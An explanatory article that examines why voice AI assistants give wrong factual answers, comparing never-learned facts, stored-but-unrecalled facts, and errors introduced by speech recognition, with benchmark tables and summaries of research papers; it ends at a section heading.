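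In May 2026, someone who asked that voice mode about a museum that opened in June 2025 was asking for a fact more than a year newer than the model's training data. GPT-Live-1, which replaced it in July 2026, has a cutoff of 31 July 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page. GPT-Live-1 could have learned the museum's opening date, but not any change to its opening hours in 2026.

A newer model doesn't always make fewer mistakes, though. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares text models that could search the web. GPT-4o made incorrect claims 12.9% of the time, gpt-5-main 9.6% and gpt-5-thinking 4.5%. But o3, a reasoning model released after GPT-4o, made them 12.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o.

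### What GPT-Live's higher scores measure

GPT-Live-1 did far better than the old voice mode in OpenAI's tests. With delegation and high reasoning effort, it scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the old mode scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web, it scored 75.2%, compared with 0.7% for the old mode.

The higher scores don't show that the voice model had learned that many more facts. A GPQA question may require several steps of reasoning from facts that both models know, so extra thinking time can raise the score without any new knowledge. In BrowseComp, the system can read the answer on a web page during the test. OpenAI compared an old model working alone with a new voice model that could call on GPT-5.5 Thinking, so the voice model, the backend, the reasoning time and the access to search all changed at once.

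*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that the biggest gains came on tasks GPT-Live-1 handed to GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives a BrowseComp score of 31.6% for GPT-Live-1 mini, which can call only the faster GPT-5.5 Instant. The difference between 31.6% and 75.2% probably comes much more from the backend than from what either voice model learned.

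To isolate the voice model's own knowledge, a tester would ask the same factual questions with delegation off, then with delegation but no search, then with both. With delegation off, the improvement from the old voice mode to GPT-Live-1 would be the closest measure of what the newer voice model had learned. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live includes no test of factual recall in any of these conditions.

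### How voice models do on recall alone

The closest available figures come from Lin and colleagues, who turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into synthetic speech in 2025. GPT-4o graded the transcript of each spoken answer three times, and the majority grade counted.

| System | Input | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime | Speech | No | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash audio | Speech | Yes | 17.0% |
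| Amazon Nova Sonic | Speech | No | 1.3% |
| Moshi | Speech | No | 0.8% |
| Cascade using GPT-5 | Speech | Yes | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | Text | Yes | 37.5% |
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | Yes | 48.3% |

The speech-to-speech models answered between 0.8% and 27.4% of the questions correctly. A voice model answering alone will therefore probably get many obscure details wrong, though how many depends heavily on the model. All the systems tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't include GPT-Live-1, GPT-Realtime-2.1 or Gemini 3.8 Live, which may do considerably better.

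The gap between speech and text doesn't measure missing knowledge either. The text models could search the web, while GPT-realtime could not. The cascade used GPT-5 to work out its answers, yet scored about 17 points lower than GPT-5 in text. The same model can't have learned fewer facts, so something else must have lowered the cascade's score.

### Facts that no model could have learned

There are some facts that no model could have learned. Suppose a small plumbing firm has never published its opening hours. It sets up a voice agent with instructions that list its services and phone number but not its hours. A caller asks whether the firm is open on Saturday, and the agent says, "Yes, from nine until one." Another caller is told "eight until noon". Both answers sound reasonable because many small firms keep such hours.

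A larger or newer model would have the same problem, and so would a backend such as GPT-6 Astra, because a web search can't find hours that nobody has put online. Kalai and colleagues point out more generally that search doesn't fix every case, because scoring that rewards guessing still rewards it when the search finds nothing. The firm can add the hours to the instructions, connect the agent to a calendar, or tell it to take a message when it has no information.

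The same applies to anything that changes after the cutoff, such as today's prices, a table booked ten minutes ago, or a museum closing early because of snow. The never-learned explanation is certainly right for facts like these unless the information reaches the model during the call.

### What should follow if the fact is missing

If the model never learned the opening year, rewording the question should not reliably produce it. A caller could ask when the museum opened, how old it is or which year it first let visitors in. The answers might vary, but 1974 should come up no more often than it would by chance. If the developer adds "The museum opened in 1974" to the instructions, the assistant should answer correctly in new sessions.

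The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because supplying the year would also help a model that had stored 1974 but failed to recall it. Only the failed rewordings favor a missing fact over a failed recall, and even then the tester may not have found the wording that works.

If the assistant never learned the facts it gets wrong, its errors should also depend on what was in the training data. It should do worse on places that few texts mention and on events after its cutoff. A model with a later cutoff should get some of the events between the two cutoffs right, even with the same sampling settings.

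A model that gives the right answer on a second try may not have known it. Users often suspect that it did, and another Astral Codex Ten commenter wrote that the AI often does know the answer, because asking again after an obvious mistake usually produces the right one. A reply in the same discussion argued that telling a model its answer is wrong makes a different answer likely, whatever the model knows. The user's objection rules out one candidate, and the next guess may be right by luck.

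The suspicion is still serious for facts the model could have learned. A wrong opening year can be a failure of memory if a public web page gives the right one, unlike a wrong answer about the plumber's unpublished hours. Tests of leading text models suggest that they encode most of the facts they are asked about, including many they get wrong, so rarity alone doesn't show that the model never learned 1974.

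## The view that the fact is stored but not recalled

A model may have learned in training that the museum opened in 1974 and still give the wrong year on a call, much as a person can fail to recall an old teacher's name until they see a school photograph. If the caller's short question isn't enough for the model to recall 1974, the model spreads its probability over other plausible years.

The main evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion. The title contrasts facts a model never learned (empty shelves) with facts it has stored but can't recall (lost keys). The team tested 13 text models on facts from Wikipedia and found that failure to recall stored facts caused most of the strongest models' errors.

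### How the test separates storage from recall

Outsiders can't inspect the networks of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so Calderon and colleagues defined storage by what a model can do. They built a benchmark, WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact. In one, the model has to continue a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the answer. For Oasis, the passage might be a few sentences about the band's early days that end with "played their first gig at". The other uses the same passage but replaces the last sentence with a question, because models trained to chat don't always continue a text in the expected way.

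Four ordinary questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in a more conversational style. The other two ask the reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. The score for a question q ignores answers that are too vague to mark:

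g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The two definitions use this score differently:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions.

Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly in seven of eight attempts. It encodes the fact, even if it gets the other encoding question wrong every time. Without the passage, it names the Boardwalk in six and five of eight attempts at the two direct questions, but names Oasis in only two and three attempts at the reversed ones. It therefore doesn't know the fact. Its wrong answers are recall failures, meaning wrong answers about a fact that the model encodes. (The scores in this example are made up.)

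The team ran every model with and without thinking, meaning the intermediate steps a model generates before it answers, and collected about 4.5 million answers. For the encoding questions, the team counted only answers given without thinking, so that a model couldn't pass by working out a fact it had not stored.

### How often the models failed to recall a fact

The table shows the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts. It leaves out facts that a model knew with thinking despite failing both encoding questions, which made up 1% or less of the facts for each model.

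| Model | Knows without thinking | Knows only with thinking | Encodes but doesn't know | Doesn't encode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

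Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking let Gemini 3 Pro recall 58% of its encoded but unrecalled facts and GPT-5 recall 64%. Across the models trained to think before answering, the range was 40% to 65%.

Larger models stored many more facts, but their recall did not improve as much. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share that it had stored but did not recall rose from 13% to 32%. A small voice model would therefore probably lack many facts, whereas a large one would more often have the fact but fail to recall it.

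The newest models in the test were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which are older than the GPT-6 models that developers can now pair with GPT-Live-1. A newer model isn't always better, though, since GPT-5.2 encoded and knew fewer of the facts than GPT-5 did.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. GPT-5 encoded 91% of the rare facts and 98% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled only 53% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 78% of the popular ones.

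This complicates the argument that the model never learned the fact. Both that explanation and recall failure predict more errors about obscure places, so a voice assistant that does badly on small museums and well on famous ones could have either problem.

Reversed questions were also harder, a problem earlier researchers had named the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 83% when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and 74% when it ran the other way. With multiple-choice questions, it scored 86% on direct questions and 91% on reversed ones. The team concludes that the model has stored the link in both directions but struggles to produce the answer in one of them. That conclusion is less certain because a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the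 other three options.

The reversal curse probably doesn't explain the caller's wrong years. A typical article would put the name before the year, as in "The Tilbrook Museum opened in 1974," so "When did the Tilbrook Museum open?" is easier to answer than "Which local museum opened in 1974?"

The team ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's wording with conversational ones, and found that wording had no significant effect on scores. Recall of individual facts may still depend on wording, since the tests compared scores across the whole benchmark. Even so, a caller who rephrases the question three times and never hears 1974 has learned little about whether the model stored it.

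### When the surrounding text causes the error

A model can also fail to recall a fact because of the text that comes before the question. In April 2024, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues at the Technion and Google separated missing knowledge from failed recall in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*. They sorted questions by sampling five answers to each. If none was right, they counted the model as not knowing. If one to three were right, they counted it as considering the right answer among several, and if four or five were right, as knowing.

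Five answers are too few to sort the borderline cases reliably. With the made-up distribution for the Tilbrook Museum, in which 1974 has a probability of 15%, all five answers would be wrong about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), and one to three would be right about 55% of the time. The same model could therefore be placed in either of the first two groups by chance.

The team's second paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), used a stricter rule. Each model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, after seeing three sample questions with correct answers. The researchers counted the model as ignorant if it never gave the right answer and as knowing if it gave it all six times. They set aside questions it answered correctly one to five times.

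They then put the known questions back to the model in four new settings:

- Truthful: an instruction to give factual, precise answers.
- Persona: a request for help written in the style of an invented character.
- Alice-Bob: a story with spelling mistakes about a weaker student who needs only two right answers out of four.
- Snowballing: three sample questions with wrong answers.

The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small text models. Depending on the model, question set and setting, they got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. Wrong sample answers caused the most errors, but even the truthful setting produced errors on 4% to 12% of known questions. Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific in the truthful setting. The instruction may not have caused these errors, because this setting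 also gave the model one sample question instead of three.

In a final step, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors about facts the model knew, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors about facts it didn't know. A better prompt can therefore help a model recall some of the facts it has stored.

A voice agent's instructions come before every question, so two businesses that use the same model could get different facts from it. But each business normally starts every session with the same instructions. These instructions could make the assistant worse at recalling the opening year in general, but they wouldn't by themselves make it say 1972 on one call and 1968 on the next. A model whose answers change that much would also usually fall into the middle group, which the second paper left out.

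The three models often failed on different questions. Among questions whose answers two models had both stored, the ones each model got wrong in the new settings overlapped by only about 10% to 36%. If the same holds for GPT-Live-1 and its backend, one may produce a year that the other has stored but can't recall.

### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Saying when a museum opened doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, so it is odd that thinking helps. Thinking may help only by making the answers more varied, which would give the right one more chances to come up. Calderon and colleagues checked this by counting how many of the eight answers to each question were right. Extra variety could raise that count from zero to two, but it couldn't make a model right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one right answer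 and the number the model consistently got right.

The results were different for Gemma 3, which has no such training, so the team prompted it to reason step by step. All but the smallest version then gave the right answer at least once on more questions, but gave it consistently on fewer. Telling some assistants to think step by step could therefore make their answers less stable.

Another possibility is that the model deduces the answer from other facts. If so, thinking should also help with facts that the model doesn't encode. Thinking recovered less than 20% of those, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded ones. This favors recall but doesn't rule out deduction, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

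In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the process more directly, using three text models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from templates.

The team measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for up to 100 attempts. Reasoning raised it for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A model that guessed at random among 100 years would hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time, so a high pass@100 doesn't prove knowledge on its own. Comparing the results with and without reasoning is more informative, because the same network produced both.

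To find out why reasoning helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. Part of the benefit therefore came from the extra computation a model does while generating tokens, regardless of their content. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, after which performance declined.

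In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered without reasoning that the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington in 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the reasoning contained no useful information about her. It also answered correctly after the long filler but not after the short one.

Filler never matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then supplied the remaining facts with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. Without reasoning, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the earlier kings. For the Tilbrook Museum, a useful fact might be the name of the mayor who cut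 the ribbon.

This kind of recall can also fail because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning texts whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. A hard question could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question, and still found a gap. Two sessions that use the same reasoning model could therefore produce different related facts and give different opening years.

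### What a voice model may lose by answering at once

A live voice model that starts speaking immediately has little time to think first. If it resembled GPT-5 in the WikiProfile test, answering without thinking would make it miss 21.5% of the facts, all of which it had stored and could have recalled by thinking. This is an inference from text models, and the share could be quite different in live voice.

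The delay can be long for a phone call. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, generating 2,048 tokens would take about 20 seconds. Shorter reasoning may recover many of the same facts.

Experiments with audio models give little direct evidence on recall. Lin and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3, an open model that accepts audio, with and without its thinking mode. Thinking increased the average wait from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds across all their tasks, while accuracy on the spoken SimpleQA questions fell from 1.5% to 1.1%. This is weak evidence against the recall view, because a model that gets almost every question wrong may have stored few of the answers.

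*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) had more success with Moshi, a speech-to-speech model, on math problems. Reasoning in text was about as accurate as reasoning aloud and much shorter, averaging 119 tokens compared with 369, so silent reasoning in text could keep the pause short. But recalling a date is a different task from solving a math problem, and the result may not carry over.

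Another way to save time is to start thinking while the caller is still speaking. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) tested a voice agent that does this. On one benchmark, the average wait for the final answer was 4.39 seconds, compared with 6.90 seconds for another method that also starts early. Accuracy did not improve consistently, and it fell from 67.95% to 66.85% on a second benchmark and from 57.24% to 55.49% on a third. The approach would probably help little with "When did the Tilbrook Museum open?", because the question is almost over by the time the caller names the museum.

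A voice model can avoid some of the loss by delegating to a backend that reasons, or by reasoning while it speaks, as Gemini 3.8 Live does. But GPT-Live-1 may not delegate a question as simple as the museum's opening year, even when the backend would have recalled the year. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that complex questions benefited more from reasoning than simple ones, so a question's apparent complexity is a poor guide to whether reasoning would help.

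Calderon and Yona (2026) acknowledge in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the WikiProfile work, that it remains unclear how to decide when a model should think. A developer could avoid this decision by telling the voice model to delegate every request for a specific date, name or price, however simple it seems. That would delay answers to questions the voice model could have answered correctly by itself.

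### How much the encoding test can prove

The 95% to 98% encoding rates apply to facts that models are unusually likely to have learned. The team chose Wikipedia because companies probably give it priority in training, and took the facts from the introductions to its pages. The team also dropped any fact if a search-based check found more than one possible answer to a question about it. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile have a Wikipedia page. The results therefore don't imply a 95% chance that a model has stored 1974 as a museum's opening year if that year appeared once in a local newspaper.

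The encoding questions also help the model a lot, because the passage is typically about 100 words long and can contain strong clues. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money and names three of the founding members with their instruments, and the model has to name the bassist. A caller who asks a one-line question doesn't give the model this much context.

The rule that more than half the answers must be right guards against lucky guesses. A model guessing among ten equally likely years would get at least five of eight attempts right only about 0.04% of the time. But a model could still pass by deducing the answer. If a passage says that the museum opened for the town's 700th anniversary, and the model has stored the town's founding year, 1274, it could answer 1974 every time without having stored the opening year.

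Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that were easy to guess from the passage. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't give the answers away to every model. But a larger model can make better use of clues, so some of the improvement with size may come from deduction rather than storage.

The definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding questions but all four ordinary ones. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, with or without a passage, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the passages made no difference. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

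The direct questions alone are a better guide for a caller who asks in the usual direction. On those questions, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 87% of the facts it encoded, compared with about 74% when it also had to answer the reversed questions. The share it failed to recall was therefore about half as large, at 13% instead of about 26%.

A failed encoding test isn't conclusive either, because the model might have learned the fact from a different text and need a different passage to produce it. "Encoded" describes what a model can produce under particular conditions, not something anyone has found inside the network.

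Recall failure alone also doesn't explain why the years change. A model that can't recall 1974 might say 1972 on every call. To give three different years, it must also sample from several candidates, just as it would if the fact were missing. WikiProfile's grades don't measure whether wrong answers match, only whether each answer is right.

Whether a fact is stored or missing matters more when choosing a remedy. Thinking or a few related facts may help the model recall a year it has stored, but not one it hasn't. Putting the year in the instructions helps in either case, but only if the assistant has understood which museum the caller means. WikiProfile's questions were typed, with every name spelled correctly, whereas a live voice model has to recognize the name from sound.

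## The view that speech itself loses or distorts facts

Recognizing the museum's name is only one of the difficulties that speech adds. Even if the network has stored 1974, speech can produce a wrong year in three places:

- Hearing the question: the model mistakes "Tilbrook" for "Millbrook" and answers about another museum.
- Reaching the fact: the model gets the name right but recalls the year less reliably than it would from a typed question.
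- Speaking the answer: the model's own text contains 1974, but the audio says something else.

### When the model mishears the name

Names are hard to recognize because the rest of the sentence often gives few clues to them. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) gives an example from a lecture that mentions two scientists, Seitz and Lorenz. The speech recognition program Canary wrote "zeitz" and "lawrence", and another program, Whisper, wrote "zaitz" and "lawrence". Both got the other 38 words right.

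The usual measure of such mistakes, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Here it is 2 out of 40, or 5%, which sounds low even though both names are wrong. A caller who asks "When did the Tilbrook Museum open?" needs the program to get "Tilbrook" right.

A language model corrected both names when it revised the transcript using the context of the lecture. Using sound alone worked less well. In another recording, replacing a name with a random similar-sounding one turned Margaret Mead into "margaret mit". A one-line question about a museum offers much less context than a lecture does.

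A misheard name can also make a search fail. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) examines systems that transcribe a spoken question and look up documents to answer it, and attributes most of their failures to corrupted names in the question. One remedy it tests is to transcribe the same recording at five temperatures and search with every version, in case one has the right name.

The problem remains even without a separate transcription program. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with cascades, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, using the same underlying language model in both. The words of the question appeared as text inside the speech models, which depended on that text to answer. When background noise was as loud as the speech, the speech models lost the advantage they had in clean audio and did up to 7.6% worse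 than the cascades.

Mishearing can explain why the year changes between calls. If the caller says the museum's name a little differently each time, or a truck passes during the second call, the model might mishear the name in two different ways and give the correct years for two other museums. If a misheard name matches no museum the model has learned about, it can only guess. If the year still changes when a tester plays the same clean recording in every session, sampling is a more likely cause.

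### Tracing a spoken fact through the network

Developers usually build a speech model by taking a text model and training it further on audio. Most of its facts therefore come from text, and a spoken name may not trigger recall as well as a typed one. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, investigated this with causal tracing, a method that damages the input and then repairs one part of the network at a time. For the prompt "The capital of Italy is", it takes three runs:

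1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save its internal values and record the probability it gives to "Rome".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "Italy", which makes "Rome" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved value of one component, such as one layer's output at one token.

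The indirect effect measures how much that one component helps:

indirect effect = P(Rome | noise, component restored) − P(Rome | noise)

Suppose the probability of "Rome" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after the repair. The indirect effect is then 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Repeating this for every layer and position, and averaging over many facts, shows where recall happens. In text models, the strong effects are at the subject's name, here "Italy", and in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt.

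Modica and colleagues tested SpiritLM, an open model built on Llama 2 that accepts both text and speech. They took prompts from a set of nearly 1,000 facts that an older text model got right, and made spoken versions with a synthetic voice. An alignment program found where each recording named the subject, so that the team could add noise to that part. SpiritLM answered in text whether the prompt was written or spoken.

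Across 754 prompts, the results for typed questions nearly matched those for the original Llama 2, so the audio training had left the text pathway intact. With spoken questions, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject's name. The team concludes that the mechanism for recalling facts only partly carries over to speech.

This doesn't show how often spoken recall fails, because the researchers selected prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly in the form they were testing. The effects could also be weaker simply because a spoken name takes up many short sound tokens, so restoring one of them may repair less of the damage than restoring a text token. Modica and colleagues say they can't tell whether the partial transfer comes from noise in the experiment or from the way they matched sound tokens to text tokens. Some of the audio may also have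 been unclear, since a small version of Whisper transcribed the prompts with a word error rate of 19%.

### Text inside speech models

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (June 2026), Sternberg, Maimon and Adi looked for words inside speech models. The models had been trained on sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence, but had not been trained to transcribe speech. The researchers converted each layer's values into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When a voice said "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" appeared inside one model, although nobody had spoken it.

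The team wrote 282 short prompts with one-word answers and turned them into synthetic speech. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the word being spoken was among the ten most likely tokens in at least one layer 62% of the time. The correct answer was among the top ten 42% of the time.

To test factual knowledge, the researchers paired each true statement with a false one, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". A model scored a point if it gave the true version a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. The more of the spoken words appeared as text inside a model, the higher it tended to score on facts, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Sternberg and colleagues don't claim that the internal transcription caused the better scores. Both could result from starting with a well-trained text model.

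The internal transcription also contained errors. One model turned "lime" into "line", and "Pakistan" appeared as "pack" before the voice had finished the word. A speech-to-speech model could mishear "Tilbrook" in the same way, and the developer would have no intermediate transcript to check.

The facts in this test were very easy. Of the 282 prompts, 58 were simple sums, 35 asked for opposites and 30 asked for capital cities. The results are weak evidence about whether a model can recall the opening year of a small museum when the question is spoken.

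### Facts that a model learned from text but missed in speech

The largest gap in factual recall comes from an October 2026 experiment on updating models. Companies have far more text than recorded speech, so they mostly add new facts through text. In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts speech, on typed questions and answers covering all 14,267 facts in the PopQA collection. They then asked it the same questions in text and in a synthetic voice.

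The updated model gave exactly the right answer to 91.9% of the typed questions but only 15.2% of the spoken ones. It correctly named Topeka as the capital of Kansas when asked in text, but answered Manhattan, another city in Kansas, when the question was spoken. Longer spoken replies don't explain the gap, because a more lenient measure, which gives credit for the right words anywhere in the reply, still gave 92.1% for typed questions and 18.4% for spoken ones.

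Mishearing doesn't fully explain it either. The researchers compared the model's internal state for each of 600 spoken questions with its states for the typed versions. The closest match was the typed version of the same question 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% by chance, so the model kept a good deal of information about which question was spoken.

In a smaller experiment, Hsu, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on 1,000 facts and compared ways of improving its spoken answers. The table shows the results on 201 test questions.

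| Treatment of the spoken question | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| No change | 21.9% |
| Add the average difference between typed and spoken states | 52.2% |
| Add the team's own correction, which varies with the question | 62.2% |
| Transcribe it, then put the text to the same model | 69.2% |
| Retrain the whole model on spoken versions of all 1,000 facts | 98.0% |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the facts were already in the model. The adjustment is the same for every question and comes from comparing internal states, without using the answers, so it can't contain the capital of Kansas or any other answer. Yet it more than doubled the number of correct replies. If a company taught a similar model about the Tilbrook Museum through text alone, callers might still hear the wrong year.

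The size of the gap may be specific to this setup. All the questions used one synthetic voice, and the typed and spoken versions reached the model in different prompt formats, so some of the loss could come from the format. The experiment also tested only facts the model learned in training, not facts a developer writes in the assistant's instructions, such as "The museum opened in 1974."

Two other papers report related problems. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models often perceive audio or images correctly but fail to use the information in their answers. Having the model first write out what it perceived improved performance by an average of 7.29% across seven models. This finding concerns the content of a recording or picture, not facts learned in training. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in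 Omni Models* (2026) traces disagreements between answers to different forms of input to the internal state from which a model produces its answer. Disturbing part of that state for only one form of input made the answers disagree, but disturbing it for both forms did not.

### How large the speech-text gap is

The speech-text gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between typed and spoken versions of the same question. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that its size depends heavily on the task. The study compared the spoken performance of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with the typed performance of the text model it was built on. The average gap was 3.1 percentage points on six ordinary benchmarks. On math questions, which need more reasoning, it was 19.7 points, rising from 7.9 for elementary math to 32.6 for college math. A 512-token limit may have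 cut some of the reasoning short.

The gap also depends on the model. On the same six ordinary benchmarks, it averaged 21.2 points for the older Qwen2-Audio and 28.4 for GLM-4-Voice. Cui and colleagues' model, which receives a transcript and information about how the speaker sounded, had a gap of 0.7 points.

Part of a gap measured this way may be unrelated to hearing the question. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built eight speech models from four text models. On spoken questions, the speech models performed on average 25% below the original text models. A drop of about 9% appeared even when the researchers typed the questions, which means the audio training had damaged some of the models' existing abilities. The other 16% or so appeared only with spoken questions.

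If the sound were the only problem, transcribing the question first should reliably help. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-Omni in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, using the benchmarks BBH, which consists of reasoning puzzles, and SpeechMMLU, which has spoken exam questions on academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Typed | Spoken | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
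| BBH | 72.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| SpeechMMLU | 73.5% | 70.2% | 59.2% |

Transcription raised accuracy by 7.5 points on BBH but lowered it by 11.0 points on SpeechMMLU. Recognition errors don't explain the difference, because the word error rate in samples was slightly lower on SpeechMMLU (3.3%) than on BBH (4.7%). Transcribing also changes the format of the question the model receives, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

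Most of the BBH gap came from puzzles that require following a chain of statements about who is telling the truth. The gap was 37.6 points on those puzzles and zero on questions about following directions. An overall gap also hides some errors, because those made only on spoken questions and those made only on typed ones partly cancel out. Of 1,000 BBH questions, the model answered 233 correctly only when they were typed and 107 correctly only when they were spoken.

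### Does simple recall suffer much?

Recalling an opening year takes no chain of reasoning, so the problem is probably smaller for the museum's caller than the math and puzzle results suggest. Cui and colleagues measured a gap of only 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-Omni on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The gap on SpeechMMLU was about 3 points.

But both of those tests are multiple choice, and their questions mostly cover widely taught subjects. Recognizing "1974" among four options is much easier than recalling it unaided. The PopQA experiment used open questions and found a gap of more than 75 points, but the model had learned those facts in a late update, with no audio training afterwards. The Tilbrook Museum falls between these cases because its opening year probably appears only in text, as the PopQA facts did, but a model would normally have learned it before the audio training.

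The accuracy gap between commercial voice systems and text models depends partly on which text model is used for comparison. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-realtime answered 6.1% of their math questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 74.8% in text. But GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, answered only 10.4% correctly. GPT-realtime trailed GPT-4o by a wider margin, 10 points, on the SimpleQA questions, although GPT-4o had web search, which helps more with facts than with math.

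*τ-Voice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in customer-service tasks. In clean audio, the best commercial voice agent completed 51% of the tasks. GPT-4.1, a text model without extended reasoning, completed 54%, and GPT-5 completed 85%. This suggests that a lack of reasoning explains much more of the gap than sound does. In another comparison in the same paper, the voice agents scored 42% to 68%, GPT-4.1 scored 76% and GPT-5 scored 82%, so speech may explain more of the gap there. Realistic noise, accents and turn-taking reduced the best agent's score from 51% to 38%.

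Nearly all the controlled experiments, including the causal tracing, the 282 prompts and the PopQA update, used open models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Researchers can inspect and retrain these models, but not GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live. The commercial models may have had much more audio training, so their gaps could be far smaller.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether current live models pick up cues in a speaker's voice. Gemini 3.8 Live was 21 points less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini was 10 points less accurate than gpt-audio-mini. The average loss across seven such pairs was 10 points, but the difference was statistically clear in only three. Live models can therefore still miss information in the audio, but missing a vocal cue is different from getting a museum's name or opening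 year wrong.

### When the spoken answer differs from the text

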